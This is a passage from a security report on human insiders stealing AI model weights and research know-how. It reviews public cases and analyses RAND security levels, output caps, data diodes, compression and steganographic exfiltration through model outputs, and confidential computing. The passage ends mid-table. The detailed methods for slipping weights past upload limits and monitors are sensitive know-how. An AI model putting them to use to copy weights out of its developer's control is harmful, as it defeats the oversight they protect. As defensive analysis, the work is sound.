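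Someone who wants to make the weights public hardly needs a buyer or a machine that can run the model. The person who leaked Miqu, a Mistral model, had no need of either and uploaded it anonymously to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive jokingly suggested that the uploader might consider crediting the company. A laboratory that had lost a dangerous model would presumably demand its removal, but probably too late to matter.

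## Motives and recorded cases

The plausible motives for stealing a model are money, a job at a rival, grievance, ideology and coercion, though real cases often mix them. Motive affects what an employee would bother to take and which punishments or rewards might change their mind. It also affects which steps the theft requires, since an employee who wants to publish the model can skip those where an employee who wants to sell it is most likely to fail.

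Few relevant cases are public. The main ones are one conviction, one pending prosecution, one lawsuit and two leaks of models that the developers had already shared with outsiders. None is a confirmed theft of closed frontier weights by an employee of the developer.

### What each motive makes worth taking

An employee who wants money would struggle to find a buyer for the weights, so documents and code may be a better target. A competitor can adopt a stolen training technique without anyone outside noticing, but to run a stolen model it must keep a huge file on its servers, and its own staff could report it. This employee is also the easiest to deter, because the theft has to be profitable. Frontier laboratories pay staff partly in shares, which usually vest in stages, and someone who expects millions of dollars for staying another two years has a lot to lose. The deterrent weakens once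 the employee has sold the shares.

An insider who leaves to join or found a rival usually wants material that will help in the new job, such as code, design documents and records of failed experiments. These can blend into the new employer's work, whereas stolen weights would be much harder to explain to new colleagues. According to Techopedia's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Trade Secrets*, Apple alleged that engineers hired by OpenAI brought confidential material with them, and that some job interviews included "show and tell" sessions with Apple hardware. Threatening to sue the new employer may deter this kind of theft better than threatening the employee, since a large company has more to lose and can refuse the files.

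An employee with a grievance may care more about hurting the company than about gaining anything. Publishing the weights would hurt it, but deleting files or giving embarrassing documents to a journalist takes less effort. Punishment does little to deter someone angry enough to accept it. The company has more influence before the person acts, by handling complaints fairly and closing accounts at the moment it dismisses someone.

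One ideological motive for theft is the belief that powerful models should belong to everyone. An insider with this motive wants the complete weights in a form that others can run. The threat of prison may still deter this person, but the difficulty of selling a model won't. The developer can argue to its staff that a leak would achieve little, because open models are only a few months behind. That argument is weaker for an unreleased model that is well ahead of any public one.

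A person who thinks AI development should slow down has little reason to publish a model, because publication would give its dangerous abilities to more people. Internal documents, such as test results that the company had kept from regulators, would be more useful to them. Disclosing such documents is not necessarily theft, and the law may protect it. Staff have less reason to leak material if they trust the company's process for raising safety concerns, but a company that treats every disclosure as an attack may push worried staff towards worse methods. Wanting to slow AI development could also lead someone to sabotage a training run, which involves no copying.

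When an employee is coerced, the person making the threat chooses the target, so the weights are at risk even if the employee has no use for them. A coerced employee is not strictly a lone insider, but the company may see the same behaviour at first. Heavier penalties can backfire, because an employee who has already handed over one document may fear the police as much as the blackmailer and keep quiet. A promise to protect staff who come forward early would probably help more, especially for those with family in a country whose government might threaten them.

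### Linwei Ding and Google

The best evidence about any insider at an AI company is from the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, because prosecutors had to prove it to a jury. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI supercomputers, including its custom chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. These trade secrets concerned the machines that train and run models and did not include model weights.

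Accounts of the case give several totals. When the Justice Department announced the first charges in March 2024, it cited over 500 files. A later indictment raised this to more than 1,000 unique files, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Two thousand pages were in evidence at the trial.

Ding seems to have wanted to become an entrepreneur. He joined Google in 2019, and prosecutors said that he began copying files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan, and acting as its chief executive while still employed by Google. The Wire China (2026), whose reporter attended the trial, described him pitching in Beijing that November at an event run by MiraclePlus, an investment firm. He told potential investors that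 he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and, according to the Justice Department, promised in his application that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level.

Google took about a year and a half to discover the first uploads. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding copied the contents of Google's files into other documents before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In early December 2023, Google noticed another upload, made from China, and questioned him. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. Later that month he downloaded the files he had uploaded earlier to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later. Google searched his full network history only after it learned that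 he had appeared in Beijing as the head of another company.

The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts also required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those seven convictions because he found the evidence for this insufficient (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution.

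In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities with links to Ding, including Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet the engineer took confidential files from one of the world's best-defended technology companies for about a year without getting caught. This makes the judge's description more useful than the sentence for assessing lone insiders.

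Ding's theft doesn't show that he could have taken a model. At about 3,000 characters a page, two thousand pages of plain text come to 6 megabytes, and the 500 GB version of Mistral Large 4 is more than 80,000 times larger. PDFs take more space than plain text, but they would still be far smaller than the weights. A cap on outgoing data that stopped the weights would have let Ding's files through.

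### xAI's suit against a former engineer

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in a federal court in California in August 2025. According to the complaint, Li had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files to his own storage shortly before he resigned in July. xAI said that it found the copying in August when it reviewed its logs, and that Li admitted taking files at a meeting with his lawyer present. In September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. An order of this kind protects the company while a case continues. It is not a finding that the allegations are true.

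xAI described the material as trade secrets about its technology and did not announce a theft of weights. If its account is correct, the motive was a job at a rival, and the sale of the shares fits the idea that unvested pay restrains people only for as long as they are waiting for it. The logs helped xAI build a case, but they did not keep the files inside the company.

### The recorder at OpenAI

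In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder, concealed with toilet paper, in the back of a television in an executive conference room on 30 September. The company determined that someone had installed it on about 28 September. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to enter it or attend meetings there.

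Prosecutors allege that Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which summarises CNBC reporting. They say that dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and that many of these involved what "may be trade secrets". Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that investigators found AI-generated transcripts, which he had sorted by date and content. Prosecutors also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026).

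Staff found the recorder about two days after its installation. If the recordings run through the whole of September, as prosecutors allege, then someone was recording meetings for weeks before that device was in place, and the two-day figure may overstate how quickly OpenAI's defences worked.

OpenAI says that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). No court has tested this statement.

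Nobody has established a motive. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to an AI venture, and that he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. When Ortutay and Marcelo (2026) covered the first bail hearing in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, prosecutors had not said what he wanted to do with the recordings. His lawyers pointed out that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was close to becoming a citizen. They said his one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, which he had booked more than two weeks before the alleged installation, were for paternity leave.

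Magistrate Judge Alex Tse's view of the evidence changed between hearings. In October he kept Alfozan in custody, partly because the Saudi government had offered to pay his bail, but on 24 November he granted release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not complete. The next day they asked a court to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was expected on 3 December. Jury selection should begin on 20 January 2027.

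This is a case of a lone insider if Alfozan made the recordings for himself, for instance to improve his prospects in his next job, and a case of state recruitment if a government directed him. The public evidence so far does not settle which, and he may be acquitted.

### Who leaked LLaMA and Miqu

The two well-known leaks did involve weights, but neither came from a developer's own employee as far as anyone has shown.

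Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a copy. The leak probably came from an approved recipient or someone who got the file from one, but nobody has publicly identified the person, and the motive is unknown. Giving the model away suggests a belief in openness, but the person could equally have wanted attention or to cause mischief. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process, and it continued to share the model with researchers.

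Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attributed the Miqu leak to an employee of a client but named neither. He wrote in January 2024 that the file was a compressed version of an old model. He also said that it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a file. A watermark can help a developer trace a leak and may deter a recipient who knows about it, but it cannot retrieve the file.

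Complete copies of both models were already outside the developers' servers, so no control on those servers could have prevented either leak. The cases are more useful as evidence about motive, because they show that some people will give a model away without payment.

### Where the controls failed

More is publicly known about some cases than others. The last column of the table is an inference from the published accounts, and the entries for xAI and OpenAI assume the allegations are true.

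| Case | The person's position | What left | Time before discovery | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Software engineer, convicted | Over 2,000 pages on AI supercomputers | About a year and a half from the first uploads | Monitoring of uploads to personal accounts |
| xAI | Engineer, defendant in a civil suit | Confidential files | A few weeks | Limits on copying to personal storage |
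| OpenAI | Engineer, awaiting trial | Recordings of meetings | About two days for the device, up to a month for the recordings | Control of entry to a sensitive room |
| LLaMA | Unknown, probably an approved recipient | Complete weights | Immediate, because the leaker published them | None remained once recipients had copies |
| Miqu | Employee of a client, according to Mistral | Compressed weights | Immediate, because the leaker published them | None remained once the client had a copy |

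In the three employee cases, the companies could reconstruct events afterwards, Google from network logs, xAI from its own logs and OpenAI from camera footage, but they had no barrier that worked at the time. This pattern partly reflects which cases become public, since a company can hardly sue or help to prosecute someone without such records. Still, it supports the view that logging alone does not prevent theft. An employee who plans to leave the country or start a new job within weeks may not care that the company will eventually work out what happened.

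In two of the three cases, the person had a new employer or company in mind. The same may be true of Alfozan, if the prosecutors' account of the Saudi job offers is right. None of the three appears to have acted out of a belief about AI, though three cases are far too few to rank the motives. Defence contractors have a much longer record of insider thefts, with a wider range of motives.

### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

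All three employees have been accused or convicted of taking know-how, not weights. RAND's newer study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, covers such know-how under the name "algorithmic insights". It adapts the 2024 method to these insights and identifies 44 attack vectors in nine categories, compared with 38 for weights.

Because an insight is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, a company that locks or deletes one copy leaves the others. Insights are also tiny. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey one. Photographs show the difference well. In a separate prosecution, the Justice Department alleges that a couple photographed hundreds of computer screens showing confidential information from Google and another company, 24 of them on the night before a trip to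 Iran. Those two are not lone insiders, and the claims are unproven, but the method plainly suits diagrams and text. It is hopeless for weights. If a screen could display 2,500 bytes at a time, copying a 500 GB model would take

500,000,000,000 ÷ 2,500 = 200,000,000 photographs.

Theft of an insight can also be hard to prove. A rival that adopts a similar training method may have discovered it independently, or may have hired a researcher who cannot forget what worked at a previous job. Finding a company's weights on a rival's server is much stronger evidence of theft. Lawsuits therefore deter the theft of ideas less than the theft of files.

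The study's main proposal is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight and each person sees only what the job requires. The measures at the first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice in companies. The third level adds formal classification of insights, network separation, insider-risk controls and supplier checks. The two highest levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work and travel. Some of these measures might take years and need government support.

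Compartmentalisation hinders research, because researchers make progress partly by talking to each other. A rule that kept two teams apart might protect both teams' methods but prevent a discovery that would come from combining them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the protection a company would probably need against a given attacker if it has decided to protect a given insight, but they don't tell companies which insights justify hindering research in this way.

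The alleged bugging at OpenAI points to a further limit of separating knowledge by team. Executives need to hear from every team, so a recorder in their conference room could collect conclusions that no single engineer was supposed to know. The company therefore has to guard executive meetings more strictly than any one team's files, even though the people in the room may think they are just talking.

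In the recorded thefts, insiders took know-how, which is a reason for a laboratory with limited money for security to protect know-how first. The laboratory has to weigh this against RAND's reasons for starting with the weights. Know-how also takes longer to exploit. Ding's investors, for example, would have had to pay for a supercomputer before his documents were worth anything to them.

### What the missing cases could mean

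Neither the Ding trial nor the OpenAI prosecution has supplied the confirmed theft of weights that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* looked for and did not find. How much this absence proves depends on two rates that nobody knows:

expected public cases = thefts × share that companies discover × share of those that become public.

Suppose that companies discover 30% of thefts and that 20% of the discovered ones become public. Each theft then has a 6% chance of appearing in the record. If ten thefts had taken place independently, the chance of seeing none of them would be

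(1 − 0.06)¹⁰ ≈ 0.54, or 54%.

On those assumptions, the record would probably still be empty after ten thefts, and the chance of an empty record would fall below 5% only after 49. If companies instead discovered 90% of thefts and 80% of those became public, the chance of an empty record after two thefts would be 8%. The percentages are invented, but they show that an empty record can be almost no evidence of safety or quite reassuring, depending on how well companies watch their systems and how open they are.

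The calculation depends heavily on motive. An employee who steals weights to publish them reveals the theft by publishing, so both shares are close to 100%. The absence of such a leak is therefore good evidence that nobody has yet published the weights of a leading closed model. A thief who keeps the file or sells it to one careful buyer does not reveal the theft in this way, so the record provides almost no information about those thefts.

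Companies have understandable reasons to stay silent about thefts. The news could alarm customers and investors, and a trial may require the company to discuss the secrets it wants to protect. If an employee admits to copying files and returns them, a quiet dismissal is easier for everyone. Companies are more likely to go public when they expect to gain from it, and xAI's suit concerned an engineer who was leaving for a direct competitor. That incentive is a reason to treat a company's account with some care, though not to dismiss it.

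The known cases probably also overrepresent clumsy thieves. Google investigated Ding fully only after he had presented himself on stage as the head of another company. A more discreet employee who took the same files but waited two years to use them might never have been discovered. Ding's case therefore does not show that insiders in general are disorganised, and defences should not depend on a thief making his mistakes.

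Enforcement priorities also affect which cases become public. The Justice Department's counterintelligence staff assisted in both the Google and OpenAI prosecutions, and both defendants had foreign ties that interested investigators. Prosecutors may have less interest in an employee who takes documents to a local competitor, and such disputes may end in a private settlement. The public cases therefore cannot show what proportion of insider thieves have foreign connections. This makes them a poor basis for screening staff by nationality, which would also miss employees motivated by a grievance or a belief that the model should be free.

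## Restricted interfaces and limits on data leaving

SL3 bars everyone from reading the weights directly, including the researchers who work on them every day. Staff must use a permitted interface. RAND applies this rule to every copy of the weights because anyone who can read a file can easily copy it.

RAND suggests three ways to build such an interface. A laboratory can give staff a fixed set of reviewed functions, let them run any code they like behind an output limit, or let them work freely on a sealed-off network. The laboratory can give different people different interfaces. Its security team may reject any of the three as too weak or add its own. Making a full copy of the weights, for example to equip a new data centre, needs separate approval.

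### Reviewed functions

The simplest reviewed function is ordinary use of the model, in which a person sends text and the server returns tokens or logits (the model's scores for each possible next token).

Researchers who fine-tune models need more access, and RAND suggests giving the trusted ones two functions. One performs a forward pass, the calculation from the model's input to its output. The researcher supplies embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network, and gets back the results of the final layer. The other performs backpropagation, which runs in the opposite direction and calculates gradients, which measure how changing each number in the network would change the error. The researcher supplies the gradients for the final layer and gets back the gradients for the inputs.

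Suppose a researcher wants the model to use British spelling. Her program calls the forward pass, compares the results with the spelling she wants, calculates the gradients for the final layer and sends them back. The server can then adjust the weights itself, so she changes the model's behaviour without seeing them.

Reviewers have to look for code that leaks the weights a little at a time, as well as code that copies the whole file. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at any position the user specifies. One weight is worthless, but an engineer can call the function repeatedly to collect the rest. At a million calls a second, reading out a model with a trillion weights would take about 11.6 days. A function that accepts an arbitrary loss, the formula that measures how wrong the model's output is, has the same flaw. Training software normally reports the value of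 the loss, so a researcher who can supply any formula can choose one whose value reveals a weight.

This approach therefore depends on reviewers noticing every such trick. RAND asks only that the functions be "difficult to abuse", and its discussion of SL5 lists preventing extraction through gradients and inference results as an unsolved problem. Researchers recovered the embedding matrix of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access, so even a narrow function can leak part of a model.

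### Free code behind an output limit

Some research needs code that can't be reviewed in advance. RAND's second option is to let researchers run any code on the server that holds the weights, but limit how much data comes out. In its example, the server has one connection that carries code and data in, and another that carries results out at no more than 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour.

A laboratory can enforce the one-way connection with a data diode, a device whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) contrasts this with a firewall, whose rules an attacker can change by exploiting a flaw in its software. An insider who administers the firewall could change the rules without exploiting a flaw.

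The output limit works because the weights are so large. Take a 1 TB model, half the size of Mistral Large 4 at 16 bits. Over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, the transfer takes

1,000,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

With the cap, the amount that can leave in a year is

400,000 × 24 × 365 = 3,504,000,000 bytes, or about 3.5 GB.

That is 0.35% of the model per year, so extracting the whole file would take 285 years. It is also within RAND's suggested limit, which keeps total output for all users below 1% of the size of the weights per year.

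RAND justifies the low cap on the grounds that a researcher cannot read more than about 100 bits per second. The cap allows about 111 bytes, or 889 bits, per second, so RAND may have confused bits with bytes. This doesn't affect the yearly total, and the cap is more than enough for a researcher who only wants to read results.

RAND also suggests a much more generous limit, a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher to use as they wish. One researcher could then take out 12 GB a year, or 1.2% of a 1 TB model. RAND would also set a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50, but 50 researchers could together take out 600 GB a year, or 60% of the model. To keep their combined total within 1% of the model a year, the laboratory would have to cut each quota to about 17 megabytes (MB) a month.

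For a lone insider, the relevant figure is the quota on one account. At 12 GB a year, extracting the full file would take 83 years. The combined quota matters if account holders collude or if one of them gains control of colleagues' accounts.

### An isolated network

The third option has no output limit. Engineers can run any code and look at anything, including the weights, on a computer or network with no outside connection. The laboratory disables USB, Bluetooth and every other external link, and guards stop anyone from bringing storage or other electronic devices into or out of the room.

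People can still take out whatever they can memorise or write on paper, but the weights are far too large for that. RAND also assumes that guards can keep digital devices out, which is less certain, and it warns that this may become harder over time. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB. The thief would still need something to plug it into, so the laboratory has to disable the ports as well as search people.

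RAND considers this approach promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but more expensive and harder to scale. Location adds to the cost. Thiergart said in 2025 that putting data centres and engineering staff in the same place would be extremely hard, because frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert. A laboratory could build an isolated room near its offices, but the room would need its own AI chips and its own copy of the weights, which the laboratory would also have to guard.

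### What the restrictions cost researchers

Whether output limits are compatible with normal work, which RAND's experts could not agree on, probably depends on the research. Someone who runs a test and reads the score needs a few bytes. An interpretability researcher may want the activations, which are the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next. Suppose that a model has 100 layers and each passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. The activations then come to

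100 × 10,000 × 2 = 2,000,000 bytes, or 2 MB per token,

and a 1 GB monthly quota covers 500 tokens, which is about 375 words of text.

The researcher can avoid this by analysing the activations on the server and exporting only a chart. That works well for someone who knows what to look for, but less well for browsing. RAND also warns that people could use up a quota by accident, and it thinks laboratories may need to develop more compact ways of sending results.

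Existing software is another obstacle. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability tools, as researchers normally use them, satisfy none of its three options. A debugger, for instance, lets a programmer pause a program and inspect anything in its memory, including the weights if the program is running an AI model. The laboratory has to adapt such tools to run next to the weights and return limited results, or confine them to the isolated network.

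*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against the most capable state attackers, would run training, fine-tuning and interpretability work inside "weight enclaves", where the weights are held, so that the data from this work never uses up the output limit. Staff must test and sign all code before it runs there. Each enclave must also fit in one facility, and any transfer above the limit must go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They suggest, speculatively, that couriers could carry gradients between sites once a day.

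A laboratory worried only about its own employees would not have to go that far. But neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues measured how much such restrictions slow research, so the argument about this slowdown still rests on predictions.

### How small a useful copy can be

The times of 83 and 285 years are for taking the whole file, but RAND reckons that a quarter of a 4-bit copy might be enough. If the 1 TB model uses 16 bits per weight, the 4-bit version takes up 250 GB and a quarter of that is 62.5 GB. One account with a 1 GB monthly quota would need about five years to release that much, and fifty such accounts would need 38 days.

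Recent research makes partial theft more plausible, though it has not shown that a quarter is enough. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) removed between 10% and 50% of the experts from three open models without retraining them, but did not test keeping only a quarter. They report minimal loss of quality and note that the method can be combined with storing each weight in fewer bits. In their largest model, 116 billion of the 122 billion parameters belong to experts, so keeping a quarter of the experts would leave about 29% of the file.

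*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) removed 25% and 50% of the experts from two smaller models and tested them on a web-hosting company's own tasks. Pruning visibly damaged their output. When the models wrote marketing emails, about 90% to 95% of each significant loss came from failures such as invalid code, broken mobile layouts and text that never stopped. A company could not use such a model as it stood, but a thief might be able to repair such faults with some fine-tuning.

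Compression could shrink the file further. Businesses compress models to run them cheaply, so they need a version that works immediately, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They replaced each small group of weights with the closest entry in a short list of typical patterns, then retrained the restored model.

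Brown and colleagues got their best result with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. At 1.15 bits per weight, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The retraining used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse after a shorter retraining, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight.

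Brown and colleagues also suggest, on much thinner evidence, that large models may compress 100-fold or more. They found that the weights of Llama-3-70B changed little when compressed to 0.1 bits each, but they did not fully test how well the compressed model worked.

The table applies these results to the 1 TB model, with data leaving at a steady rate. The last row is speculative.

| Copy | Size | Open 1 Gbit/s link | 400 KB an hour | One account, 1 GB a month | Fifty accounts |
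|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 16 bits per weight | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 285 years | 83 years | 20 months |
| 4 bits per weight | 250 GB | 33 minutes | 71 years | 21 years | 5 months |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 72 GB | 10 minutes | 21 years | 6 years | 44 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 62.5 GB | 8 minutes | 18 years | 5 years | 38 days |
| 0.1 bits per weight | 6.25 GB | 50 seconds | 21 months | 6 months | 4 days |

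The limits still work well against one person with one account. The theft would take five or six years, and the model will be outdated within one or two. Only the speculative compression would shorten the theft to a few months. The fifty-account column is much less reassuring, and it suggests that a laboratory should limit the total for all users rather than each account separately.

RAND advises treating a model's effective size as at most a tenth of its size in memory. That now looks sensible, and perhaps not cautious enough, since 72 GB is about 7% of 1 TB. If the laboratory applied the 1% ceiling to a tenth of the file, all of its researchers together could take out only 1 GB a year, while the monthly quotas would allow 600 times as much.

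An employee also has to make the smaller copy before taking it out. Choosing which experts to keep requires running sample text through the whole model, and compressing the weights takes substantial computing. The employee could do both on the server under RAND's second option, because that server runs any code. Brown and colleagues note that the defender might notice the extra work, although a patient attacker could spread it out.

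Making models harder to compress produced a gain of only 3% to 10%. A hidden watermark worked better. It recorded when and where a copy of the weights had been in use, took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer, and remained readable after fine-tuning. It was not tested against someone trying to remove it.

### Limits on all outgoing traffic

SL3's output limit covers researchers who run their own code, but not the servers that answer customers, which send out text all day. An engineer who controlled one of those servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography.

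Brown and colleagues estimated how long this would take. They imagined a remote hacker, but the calculation would be the same for an engineer with control of the server:

days needed = size of the compressed model ÷ (output per account per day × number of accounts × share of the output that can hide data).

The paper's example is a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters and 200,000 fake customer accounts. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of the data can carry hidden information. The theft takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, without compression and about 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the company has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, compression raises the chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2% to 83%. If each account also receives one image a day, the compressed theft takes less than four days. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic,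 and 32-fold compression exceeds the level at which Qwen2-1.5B kept almost all of its quality.

SL4 closes this route by limiting every connection out of the protected system, including the one customers use. Hardware has to enforce the limit, for example through cables that cannot carry more data, so that an administrator cannot raise it by changing a setting. RAND suggests limiting the total data leaving to about 5% of the size of the weights per year, or 50 GB for a 1 TB model, but notes that the threshold needs more research.

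A busy service could not operate within such a limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1 TB model whose servers send out about 1 TB of data a day. That service would use up a year's allowance in 72 minutes. RAND's numbers are also inconsistent between levels. At SL5, RAND allows 50 GB a month to leave the isolated network, twelve times the SL4 limit for a 1 TB model, although several people have to review and approve each transfer.

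Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, was more optimistic about finding a workable limit. He argued that a company's best model probably generates roughly as many tokens as it has parameters, because a company with far more demand would do better to train a bigger model. A 1 TB model stored at 16 bits per parameter has 500 billion parameters. At about 17 bits each, 500 billion tokens also take up roughly 1 TB, and much less when compressed. If uploads were capped near that volume, a thief would have to take over much of the company's outgoing traffic for a long time.

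Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that this could cheaply force thieves to enter the data centre in person, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence. He said he was not a security expert. He later became less confident because companies had begun to release smaller models, which are easier to steal. However, these models do much of their reasoning in text that the company need not send to the customer. A reviewer of the post replied that models would start growing again in 2026.

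One commenter raised the problem that employees may download huge amounts of model output and server logs to analyse on their own machines. Greenblatt agreed that staff could account for a large share of the traffic, and suggested moving their analysis to a neighbouring data centre with similar safeguards.

Researchers are pursuing two ways to make tighter limits practical. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, worked on shrinking the legitimate traffic. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic, which uses output limits itself. Asking a model to rewrite its answer concisely and then compressing the result reduced the answer to about 3% of its original size. A service that sends 1 TB a day would still send about 30 GB a day, so this method alone does not come close to RAND's 5% a year.

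They also tested a more radical method in which a weak model asks a strong one ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer, so only ten bits leave the strong model. On problems the strong model could solve and the weak one could not, the weak model got 23% to 72% right on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But on the easier tests it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from checking its work. The method is untested on open-ended writing, which is a large part of what customers want.

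The 2025 paper proposes checking traffic for hidden data instead of limiting its volume. A model chooses each token partly at random, but a computer can reproduce the choice from the same starting number. A separate, trusted server repeats the calculation and flags answers that the model was unlikely to have given. On a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5%, with a false-alarm rate under 1%. In their example, stealing 1 TB would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

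That gives the company months to notice, and it works even if the insider runs the customer-facing server, as long as the insider does not also control the server that checks it. It is less suited to research, where experiments may produce outputs that no standard method can predict.

### Confidential computing

Even with output limits, an administrator with full control of an ordinary server can read the unencrypted weights in its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read.

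RAND specifies what the technology must do to protect weights at SL4. The environment itself must generate the key that encrypts the weights, and the key must never leave the environment. The environment may run only code that the laboratory has audited and signed in advance, and that code may output only the model's response. The environment must also resist physical attacks, which the versions for AI chips did not do in 2024. If it meets all these requirements, an administrator can restart, move or break the server but cannot read the weights on it.

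The draft SL5 standard shows that the hardware still had gaps in March 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the features that isolate memory and verify code depended on the server's main processor, and commercial products were not designed to resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can protect themselves even when the rest of the server is compromised. They advise laboratories to approach chip makers early, because new hardware features take years to develop.

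They also found no protection in current products against composition attacks, in which someone combines several permitted operations to get data out. The function that returns one weight at a time has the same weakness, because each step passes inspection even though the full sequence would not. One possible solution is for the chip to verify the order of operations as well as each operation. Another is to permit only large, fixed blocks of code that the laboratory has checked both individually and in combination.

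Even with perfect hardware, the protection depends on the signed code. If an employee got a hidden export function through the audit, the chip would run it like any other signed code, so the laboratory has to control who can change the code and who approves changes.

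## Limits on access and two-person approval

A laboratory can make theft less likely by giving fewer people access to the weights. Anyone with access might decide to copy them, and someone else might take over that person's account. The laboratory can also require a second person's approval for the riskiest actions, so that nobody can carry them out alone.

### How the risk grows with headcount

Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting theft in any year, and that everyone decides independently. The chance that one person makes no attempt is 0.9999, so for *n* people

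chance of at least one attempt in a year = 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

With 1,000 people this comes to about 9.5%, and with 50 people about 0.5%. Over five years, the figures are 39% and 2.5%.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for AI laboratories. At 1 in 1,000, the yearly chance of at least one attempt would be 63% with 1,000 people and 4.9% with 50. The expected number of attempts is the number of people multiplied by the average chance per person, so cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 reduces it twentyfold, provided that the 50 are typical of the 1,000.

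A laboratory would presumably start by removing access from people who rarely use the weights, leaving those who know best how to copy and run them. This group would probably succeed more often, which the formula doesn't capture because it counts only attempts. Employees' decisions to attempt theft may also not be independent. A round of dismissals or a bitter argument over safety could give many employees the same grievance at once, so attempts would cluster in certain years. Still, a laboratory can decide how many employees have access, even though it can't predict which of them will turn against it.

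### The SL3 caps

RAND sets three caps at SL3. The last column applies the formula above to each.

| Kind of access | Most people allowed | Chance of at least one attempt a year |
|---|---|---|
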